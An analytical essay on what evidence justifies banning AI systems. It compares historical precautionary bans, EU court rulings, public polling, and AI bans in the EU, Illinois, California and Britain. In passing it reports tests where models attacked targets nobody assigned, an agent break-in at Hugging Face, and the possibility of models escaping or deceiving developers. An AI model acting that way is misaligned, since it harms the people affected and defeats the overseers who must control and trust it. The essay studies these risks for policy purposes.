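In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts report two measures, Belief and Plausibility, because a single number combines two kinds of uncertainty. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it will not. Both terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

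He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

- One side certainly has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Two sides certainly have none, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a natural estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The gap between 17% and 67% exists because three sides of the die are hidden. Turning the die over would close the gap, but inspecting the die would not reveal how it will land.

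For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. He obtains a probability by leaving ignorance out:

**p = C / (C + N)**

For the die this gives (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3, as before. Two very different experts can arrive at the same probability.

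| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **[0.25, 0.75, 0]** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 |
| **[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]** | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 |

An expert with no ignorance is like someone who has seen every side of a die. A lawmaker who trusts this expert would gain nothing from further research and can weigh a 25% danger against the drawbacks of a ban. An expert who is almost entirely ignorant can give the same 25% with hardly any evidence for or against a catastrophe. Research would then be very valuable, and the 25% should carry little weight, because a small discovery could change it drastically. For example, moving 0.002 from ignorance to catastrophe gives [0.003, 0.003, 0.994] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, which doubles the probability of catastrophe to 50%.

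Critics who want documented harm before a ban are in effect asking for high Belief. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, takes this position on extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says of scientific claims that "you need to be able to prove or disprove them". Advocates of a superintelligence ban are acting on high Plausibility, and the scientific consensus they ask for would mean a higher N.

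High Plausibility, however, requires no evidence. Someone who knows nothing has the triplet [0, 0, 1], which makes any catastrophe fully plausible, including one caused by a ban. Manson's objection to precaution fully applies here, so an advocate also needs some positive evidence. Requiring high Belief has the opposite weakness, because a danger that nobody has studied will always have low Belief.

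Separating evidence for catastrophe from evidence against it might show more precisely where some groups disagree. Lohn cites a study in which one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would produce those figures. The groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that this explains the gap. The worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, and considered it significant that more intelligent species had driven others extinct.

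The method does not make the guesses better informed. Lohn calls both measures attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and concedes that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice with them. Results also depend on how an analyst combines experts' views. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If those percentages instead represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Published surveys rarely show which the experts meant.

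### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Some rights and reliability critics think the extinction debate does damage however likely extinction is, because it draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias, and some headlines about its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

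Participants who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. All groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, which assumes that each person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which have a fixed number of hearing days and can spend a whole session on superintelligence while a bill on police cameras waits. Reading a few headlines is also different from following months of alarming news.

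### What polls can justify

Large numbers of people now tell pollsters that they want AI development restricted. How many depends on what the pollster offers them.

In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* says the question was about temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Because a single answer covered both measures, the poll does not measure support for the permanent prohibition alone.

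A Public First poll for Politico, carried out from 13 to 15 September, asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries whether AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause to reduce risks, or whether development of more powerful models should continue for the sake of large benefits. The poll did not mention superintelligence. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 45% and 51% chose the pause and between 31% and 40% chose to continue. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany.

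CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone with that view could reasonably answer yes to Data for Progress's question, which included a temporary pause, and still oppose a permanent ban. The polls also came out during weeks of unusually alarming news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction days before Public First began its interviews.

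None of this is evidence that AI is dangerous. In the Politico poll, 12% of respondents on average agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but they had no source of information that experts lack. Most had presumably heard the same few warnings, so their agreement adds nothing to what the people who gave those warnings already knew. The public can also be less worried than the experts. It gave a 35% chance to the smaller AI disaster that the expert panel considered more likely than not.

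Public support matters to whether a ban is legitimate. Banning superintelligence would deny everyone some possible benefits, while allowing it would expose everyone to possible danger. Someone has to choose between these risks while the facts remain unsettled, and in a democracy voters have a strong claim to make that choice. The superintelligence statement itself makes strong public support a condition for lifting its prohibition. Majority support also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that governments would be imposing a controversial belief, but the minority who reject that belief would still have to obey the law.

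Majority opinion should count for less on facial recognition. Even if most residents of a city wanted live cameras, that would not show that the police may scan the faces of those who object, because rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority would overrule.

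## What earlier bans rested on

Governments banned dangerous products and weapons long before anyone proposed banning an AI system. Some waited until many people had died, while others acted on a laboratory finding or a prediction. Their decisions indicate how much evidence lawmakers have required.

### After the deaths

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was harming workers. Around 1930 two government inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. The government responded with rules on dust. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. In 1999 Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use.

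Mesothelioma usually appears decades after a worker first breathes asbestos dust, so a ban based on recorded deaths comes too late for people who have already breathed it. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to one Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims.

Even overwhelming evidence of harm did not lead to a ban everywhere. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency prohibited most asbestos products, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule two years later. The judges objected that the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate, though they did not doubt that asbestos causes cancer. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported.

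Early deaths can also make a problem look narrower than it is. About 15 workers who made leaded petrol died of lead poisoning around 1924, according to slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate economics. The next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning among the public would develop so "insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before people noticed. By 1926 the workers' deaths were documented harm, but the much larger danger to the public was still anticipated harm. That year an American expert committee found no good grounds for a ban, let sales continue and asked for more research, most of which the industry then paid for.

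The United States dealt much faster with lawn darts, which were heavy, metal-tipped darts that players threw at a ring on the grass. From 1970 the government kept them out of toy shops and required a warning label. In April 1987 a lawn dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California. Her father campaigned for a ban, which took effect in December 1988. The Consumer Product Safety Commission attributed three children's deaths to the darts and estimated that they had sent 6,100 people to emergency rooms in eight years.

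Three deaths were enough to ban lawn darts partly because nobody could dispute the cause and the milder rule had failed. The ban also took very little away from anyone, since people can play the same game with blunt darts. The American organisation Consumer Reports recalls a Swedish official joking about the "Bodies-in-the-Street Principle", under which governments tolerate a product until harm is certain. Governments treated both asbestos and lawn darts this way, but the number of deaths needed for a ban evidently depends on what else a government would have to give up.

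### Before the first victim

By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers by burning their retinas. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol to a United Nations weapons convention. The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed for this purpose. As far as anyone knew, no army had yet blinded its enemies with such a weapon.

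The ban on blinding laser weapons rested on anticipated harm, but nobody seriously doubted the hazard. Doctors had already treated eye injuries from laser accidents, so negotiators could predict a weapon's effects from those cases rather than from theory. They also wrote the ban narrowly. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, although these can blind someone by accident, and the protocol does not forbid research or possession.

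Campaigners against superintelligence could not copy this arrangement, because a rule that allowed development and possession would not stop a system from escaping control before anyone chose to use it. The laser protocol's effect is also hard to judge. Nobody has documented a war in which soldiers were systematically blinded with lasers, but armies might have found the weapons of little use even without the protocol.

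The European Union's ban on virginiamycin rested on less certain science. Farmers added small doses of this antibiotic to feed to make animals grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that can treat human infections. In 1998 Denmark banned virginiamycin from feed after a Danish laboratory warned that bacteria in animals could become resistant to the whole class and pass the resistance on to humans. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins.

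Segnana (2002) reports in *The Precautionary Principle* that the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread, and the committee replied that it added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. The EU never lifted the ban, and in 2006 it banned all use of antibiotics to promote growth.

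### What the European courts require

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The company accused the Council of pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk" and putting political expediency before science. The court ruled against Pfizer in September 2002. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reproduces the press release, which sets out the conditions for a precautionary ban.

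The judges agreed with Pfizer that a government may not aim for zero risk or act on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. There has to be some probability of harm. But a government does not have to wait for the harm, since the point of precaution is to prevent it. Officials must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept.

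The Council could therefore overrule its own scientific committee, as long as it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The committee's remark about the rats did not count as a proper scientific opinion, because the committee had not explained it. Segnana notes that the judges looked only for manifest errors in the Council's reasoning and declined to choose between rival scientists. The judges also took into account that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread.

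Companies can win such cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* summarises a ruling from the same year in which the court annulled the withdrawal of several medicines. The judges found that the European Commission had no power to withdraw them and, in any case, had not met the legal conditions for doing so.

In 2003 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied a similar test to a national government in a case brought by Monsanto's Italian subsidiary. Italy had suspended sales of foods made from genetically modified maize, which companies had put on the market through a simplified EU procedure. The court held that a country may temporarily restrict such foods as a preventive measure, but only on detailed grounds. A purely hypothetical risk, or suppositions not yet verified, would not be enough.

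If the EU banned superintelligence and a developer challenged the ban in court, the EU could cite tests in which models attacked targets nobody had assigned to them, and the break-in at Hugging Face. The developer would answer that these findings concern existing models and that the claim about superintelligence is still conjecture. In a second case decided alongside Pfizer's, the judges allowed the Council to ban another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without asking the scientific committee about it, because researchers already knew enough about related antibiotics. To rely on that ruling, the EU would have to persuade the court that a superintelligence resembles today's agents as closely as one antibiotic resembles another. That would be difficult, but the judges' reluctance to overrule politicians on contested science would help.

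### From a duty to regulate to a duty to ban

The Pfizer and Monsanto rulings concern what a government may do. Other litigants have argued that precaution requires governments to act. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines this question in EU law. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat because it gave too little protection. In 2019, however, the higher court rejected a broader complaint that the EU's pesticide law itself violated the precautionary principle.

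Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make a similar claim about AI in international law. Their argument has roughly this form:

- Many experts think AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows the probability, but it is not zero.
- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against such a threat.
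- The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
- States therefore have a legal duty to regulate AI in order to reduce the risk of extinction.

The second premise is the most vulnerable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. Some also dispute its legal status. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether precaution had become part of general international law. A state that rejected the premise could still accept a duty to protect life, but it might insist on stronger evidence of the threat.

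Even if all the premises are true, they establish only a duty to regulate, which a state might fulfil by licensing developers, inspecting laboratories and requiring a way to shut systems down. A duty to ban would also require showing that nothing milder would reduce the risk enough. MIRI's researchers believe this about superintelligence built with current methods, but people who think testing and licensing could make such systems safe do not. The US asbestos ban failed in court because the government had not shown that milder measures were inadequate, although the evidence of harm was far better.

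Courts that find a duty to protect people tend to leave the choice of methods to governments. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It required a proper framework for cutting emissions but gave the country wide discretion over how to cut them. A court that followed this approach for AI might require a government to have a plan for preventing human extinction without prescribing a ban.

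The argument also starts from a very low threshold. If a chance above zero required a ban, Manson's objection to precaution would apply, since almost any activity could meet that test. With such weak evidence, a mild duty to investigate and regulate is easier to defend than a ban.

### Counting false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies of missed warnings about hazards such as asbestos. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The agency's 2013 report of the same title returned to the subject, partly to fill this gap.

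In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it involved actual regulation and later science showed with at least "high confidence", defined as 67–95%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

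Only four of the 88 met this standard.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **Evidence still uncertain or disputed** | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **Alarm without regulation** | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| **Critics considered only part of the risk** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk would increase another** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
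| **Genuine false alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figures are evidence against the claim that regulators constantly ban harmless things, especially since critics of regulation chose most of the examples. But four false alarms out of 88 cases is not an error rate. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the total. Among just the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one in eight was false.

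The authors acknowledge that the classification also depends on judgement. A sceptical commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that the "high confidence" threshold was subjective. A lower bar for showing that a product is harmless would move some of the undecided cases into the last row. Putting the burden of proof on the product is a precautionary choice, so the study's defence of precaution rests partly on a precautionary assumption.

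None of the four false alarms was a ban on a product already in wide use. In 1971 American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return and do as much damage as before. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that does not operate in humans. The closest case to a ban was in 1968, when American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon and then approved no further irradiated foods for many years. The review therefore provides little evidence about how often outright bans prove unnecessary.

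The fourth false alarm did kill people. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came. One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but some of his colleagues thought it would then take too long to distribute. His plan would have kept the option of vaccinating people later, though the response would have been slower if the pandemic had arrived.

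A narrow rule sometimes avoids this dilemma. Nitrites keep cured meat free of the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form carcinogens. In the late 1970s, American officials decided against a ban and instead limited the amount of nitrite in bacon and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the carcinogens.

### Costs that nobody records

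A restriction can be a mistake even when the danger is real. For much of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence agencies. The fear was reasonable, and criminals do now use encryption.

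Companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion different keys. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found such a key in eight days by trying possibilities on about 120 workstations. Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption themselves, and American programs leaked abroad. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000. In terms of the cost-benefit rule, the probability of harm was high, but the controls could prevent only a small share of it.

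Researchers discovered some of the damage only in 2015, when they found that many websites still supported the weakened encryption and that attackers could make web browsers use it. A rule meant to protect Americans had left a flaw in software they used.

Most forgone benefits are harder to find. If a ban prevents a company from developing a medicine, nobody can identify the patients it would have cured. *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacks the assumption that over-regulation does little or no harm. Food irradiation is a rare case where such a loss has been estimated. Hansen and Tickner cite US government figures showing that irradiating a tenth of American poultry could have saved up to $50 million a year, but they reply that cleaner farms and factories might have prevented the same infections.

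It is rarely possible to identify the people a successful ban protected, and nobody can name a soldier who still has his sight because of the protocol on blinding lasers. A list of historical cases therefore gives most weight to failures to ban, whose victims are visible. It understates the case for bans that worked and the case against bans that were needless.

### The tobacco companies' demand for proof

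By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 American cigarette companies ran an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, denying that the link was proven and promising to pay for research. For decades they used the remaining uncertainty to resist regulation. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 internal paper that "doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had knowingly deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

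Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They print his words next to a similar passage from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against California's AI safety bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The comparison is a good warning that a reasonable-sounding demand can serve an industry's interests, but readers can't tell from it why a particular person makes the demand. Casper and colleagues also caution against a one-dimensional view of people who ask for more evidence about AI.

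The tobacco companies acted in bad faith by publicly denying what their own scientists had told them. Outsiders could prove this only after lawsuits and leaks exposed the companies' internal documents. To make the same accusation against an AI company, critics would need comparable evidence, such as internal test results that contradict its public statements.

Officials have also been right to wait for better evidence. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Some campaigners wanted health authorities to withdraw the vaccine as a precaution. The authorities kept recommending it, and large studies later found no link. More children would have caught measles if the vaccine had been withdrawn, so waiting for more proof was the cautious choice in this case.

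### Why the comparison with AI is limited

These cases were selected for what they illustrate. The European Environment Agency looked for missed warnings that held lessons, critics of regulation looked for overreactions, and asbestos and blinding lasers are famous because they are such clear examples. A legislator therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often a ban based on anticipated harm turns out to be justified, though they can disprove sweeping claims, such as that governments never ban anything before it has hurt someone.

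Most of the cases also concerned something an inspector could identify.

| Restriction | Harm when it was imposed | What officials had to identify |
|---|---|---|
| **Asbestos** | Many thousands of deaths | A group of minerals |
| **Lawn darts** | Three deaths and thousands of injuries | A heavy dart with a metal tip |
| **Blinding lasers** | No known victims in battle | A laser designed to blind |
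| **Virginiamycin** | No proven harm to humans | One antibiotic in animal feed |
| **Encryption exports** | Mostly anticipated | Software with keys above a set length |

Some AI products are almost as easy to define. A ban on nudify services, for example, would resemble the ban on lawn darts. But a general-purpose model can help one user repair a network and another break into it, so banning the model would remove its good uses along with its bad ones. Removing virginiamycin from feed, by comparison, left farmers with other ways to raise animals and doctors with the antibiotic.

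Encryption is the closest match to AI in the table, since it was also software with many uses. Officials defined what to restrict by the length of the encryption key. Legislators could similarly limit the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model. But such limits can become outdated. Faster computers made 40-bit encryption too weak to protect anyone, and better training methods would make AI systems below a fixed computing limit more powerful, perhaps eventually as dangerous as the systems the limit was meant to prevent.

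## What lawmakers have accepted as grounds for AI bans

Lawmakers who have banned uses of AI have usually given reasons. The European Union set out its reasons most fully, in the recitals (numbered opening paragraphs) of its AI Act. Article 5 lists the banned practices. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and the first eight bans applied from 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

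### The eight original European bans

García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that the EU bans practices that nobody can use without putting fundamental rights at risk. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *Prohibited practices* that these practices inherently violate those rights. The first explanation treats the bans as a way to prevent expected harm, and the second treats the practices as wrong in themselves. The Act's recitals contain both kinds of reason.

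| Banned practice | Main stated ground | Other stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulating people's decisions** | Actual or expected harm | Loss of free choice |
| **Exploiting age, disability or poverty** | Actual or expected harm | Protection of vulnerable people |
| **Social scoring** | Violated rights (dignity, equality) | Expected exclusion of some groups |
| **Predicting crime from profiling alone** | Violated right (presumption of innocence) | |
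| **Indiscriminate collection of face images** | Violated right (privacy) | A sense of mass surveillance |
| **Emotion recognition at work and in education** | Doubtful science | Unequal power; discrimination |
| **Inferring beliefs, race or sexuality from biometric data** | Violated rights (privacy, equality) | Expected discrimination |
| **Live face identification by police** | Violated rights (private life, assembly) | Biased errors |

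None of the eight bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act rests mainly on recorded victims. The first two come closest. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording on manipulation, which covers a technique that causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely to cause" it. A regulator can therefore act before anyone is harmed. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) tre
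 lasting or irreversible harm as more likely to count as significant. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them two days after the bans began to apply, so they are better evidence of how officials interpret the bans than of why legislators voted for them.

Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits. The EU bans it when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Supporters of the ban usually pointed to China, since no European government gave its citizens a general score. The recital on social scoring lists possible consequences without citing a case in which they occurred.

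The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which a risk model took account of citizenship, was the closest Europe had to a documented case of harm from scoring people. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) gives a similar example of a banned system, one that rates people's likelihood of welfare fraud using unrelated data such as their origin. But the Dutch parents' worst losses came from the repayment rules, so even the Dutch case gives limited support to a ban on scoring.

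The ban on predicting crime also did not depend on evidence that anyone had been harmed. Its recital says the law should judge people on what they have actually done, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate program. The ban covers predictions about individuals but generally not about places, so a European police force could still buy place-based software as inaccurate as Geolitica's.

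Legislators had a record of violations to support the ban on collecting face images. In 2022 regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million for building a search engine from billions of photographs it had taken from the internet. The regulators acted because the company had processed people's data unlawfully, though few of those people could have shown that they had been injured.

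The EU banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education mainly because the science behind it is doubtful. According to the recital, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the software is unreliable. A shop may still use the software on its customers if it follows the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The software reads a customer's face no better than an employee's, so its unreliability cannot explain why the ban covers only workplaces and education. The recital's other reason, that employees and students are poorly placed to refuse, can explain this limit.

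Live face identification by police was the most disputed item, and it has the most exceptions in the final text. Police may still use it to look for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Most of the wrongful arrests described earlier followed searches of stored images, which the EU permits under conditions. The EU therefore applied the stricter rule to the practice with fewer recorded victims. Legislators were more concerned that live cameras scan everybody in the street and might discourage people from joining a protest.

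### From the Grok scandal to a ban

The EU's next ban did follow documented harm. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, traces it to the outcry over Grok's sexualised images of real people, including a fake picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The EU approved the amendment in May 2026, and it applied from 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal began. The original bans took effect nearly four years after the Commission proposed them.

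Supporters of the amendment described the harm as established and focused mostly on why milder remedies had failed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* that removing images after the harm is done is far from enough. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, felt that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with platforms. He explains in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he decided to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

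The victims also included members of the European Parliament. Entrevue cites a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that linked fifty of them to pornographic deepfakes. The ban may have passed quickly partly because some victims could vote on it, unlike most people who are wrongly arrested or lose a benefit.

*Chapter II*, an unofficial guide to the Act, now counts ten prohibitions and says that no safeguard can make a prohibited practice lawful. That is a little too strong for the new ban, which covers services designed to undress people and general image generators without adequate protections. A general image generator with adequate protections can stay on the market. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) that the rules concern a system's purpose and use and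 do not prohibit the technology itself. In practice, the rule is a use ban for nudify services and something like a behavioural red line for general image generators.

The ban took legal effect on schedule but changed little on its first day. UA.News, citing Agora Digitale Transformation, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the Act, 15 months after the deadline. That day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission also invited comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. In the cost-benefit rule given earlier, the evidence of harm (p) was about as strong as it could be, but the share of harm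 the ban prevented (e) was still small.

### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned people and companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, if the patient consents, for tasks such as transcribing a session. They may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations. A violation can lead to a fine of up to $10,000.

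Illinois lawmakers could cite some recorded harm. Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit were already public, and early in 2025 the American Psychological Association had warned federal regulators about chatbots that pose as therapists. News coverage also mentioned an experiment, in which nobody was hurt, where a chatbot advised a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine.

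The Illinois ban is aimed at services that offer therapy, so even perfect enforcement might not prevent deaths like those described earlier. Setzer was talking to a companion character, and Adam Raine to a general assistant. The ban instead extends a rule that people already accept, that nobody may practise therapy without first proving their competence to the state. Legislators only had to apply this existing burden of proof to software, which is easier than arguing for a new one.

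The ban may also keep some people from treatment that would help them. In a randomised trial published in March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave 106 adults access to a therapy chatbot called Therabot and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Some of them would have improved anyway, and a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the trial does not show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. But many people who need a therapist cannot get one, and their realistic alternative to a chatbot is a waiting list.

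### California's change from prohibition to disclosure

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a limited capability ban covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training began, developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down.

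No AI model had done any of this, so the bill rested entirely on anticipated harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out large models, though small ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Yet he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A test result or a measured trend could therefore satisfy him, at least in principle, without documented harm.

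Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In their June 2025 report, they accepted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, and recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report in writing SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers now have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models.

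This is process regulation of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is thin. But it can produce only limited evidence about near misses, because several of the incidents that developers must report involve death or bodily injury. If a model escapes and hurts nobody, its developer has to report the escape mainly if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer's duty to report a similar event could depend on how the developer interprets the agents' behaviour.

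Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later, when the danger that SB 1047 addressed was still just as hypothetical. SB 53 placed a much lighter burden on developers, and some of them, including Anthropic, supported it. The different outcomes are easier to explain by what the bills required of developers than by the evidence of harm.

### An executive restriction on Fable 5

The executive branch can also keep an AI system off the market. According to Miotti's essay in Persuasion, the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5. The controls formally limited only who could use the model, and the administration did not need a vote in Congress to impose them. If Miotti is right about their effect, they worked for a time as a capability ban.

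The evidence behind the decision is much less clear than the legal instrument. If officials acted on test results like those in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a related model, they accepted anticipated harm as sufficient grounds. If they acted on intelligence that someone was already misusing the model, their grounds were documented harm. An essay by a campaigner for a ban is not enough to establish which it was, so the episode is weak evidence of the standard of proof the American government applies.

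A government that opposes AI regulation may still accept some restrictions. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes the administration's general policy, set out in Executive Order 14409. The order rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models, but includes measures against risks to national security.

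### The British superintelligence bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, had drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists these authorities as the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence.

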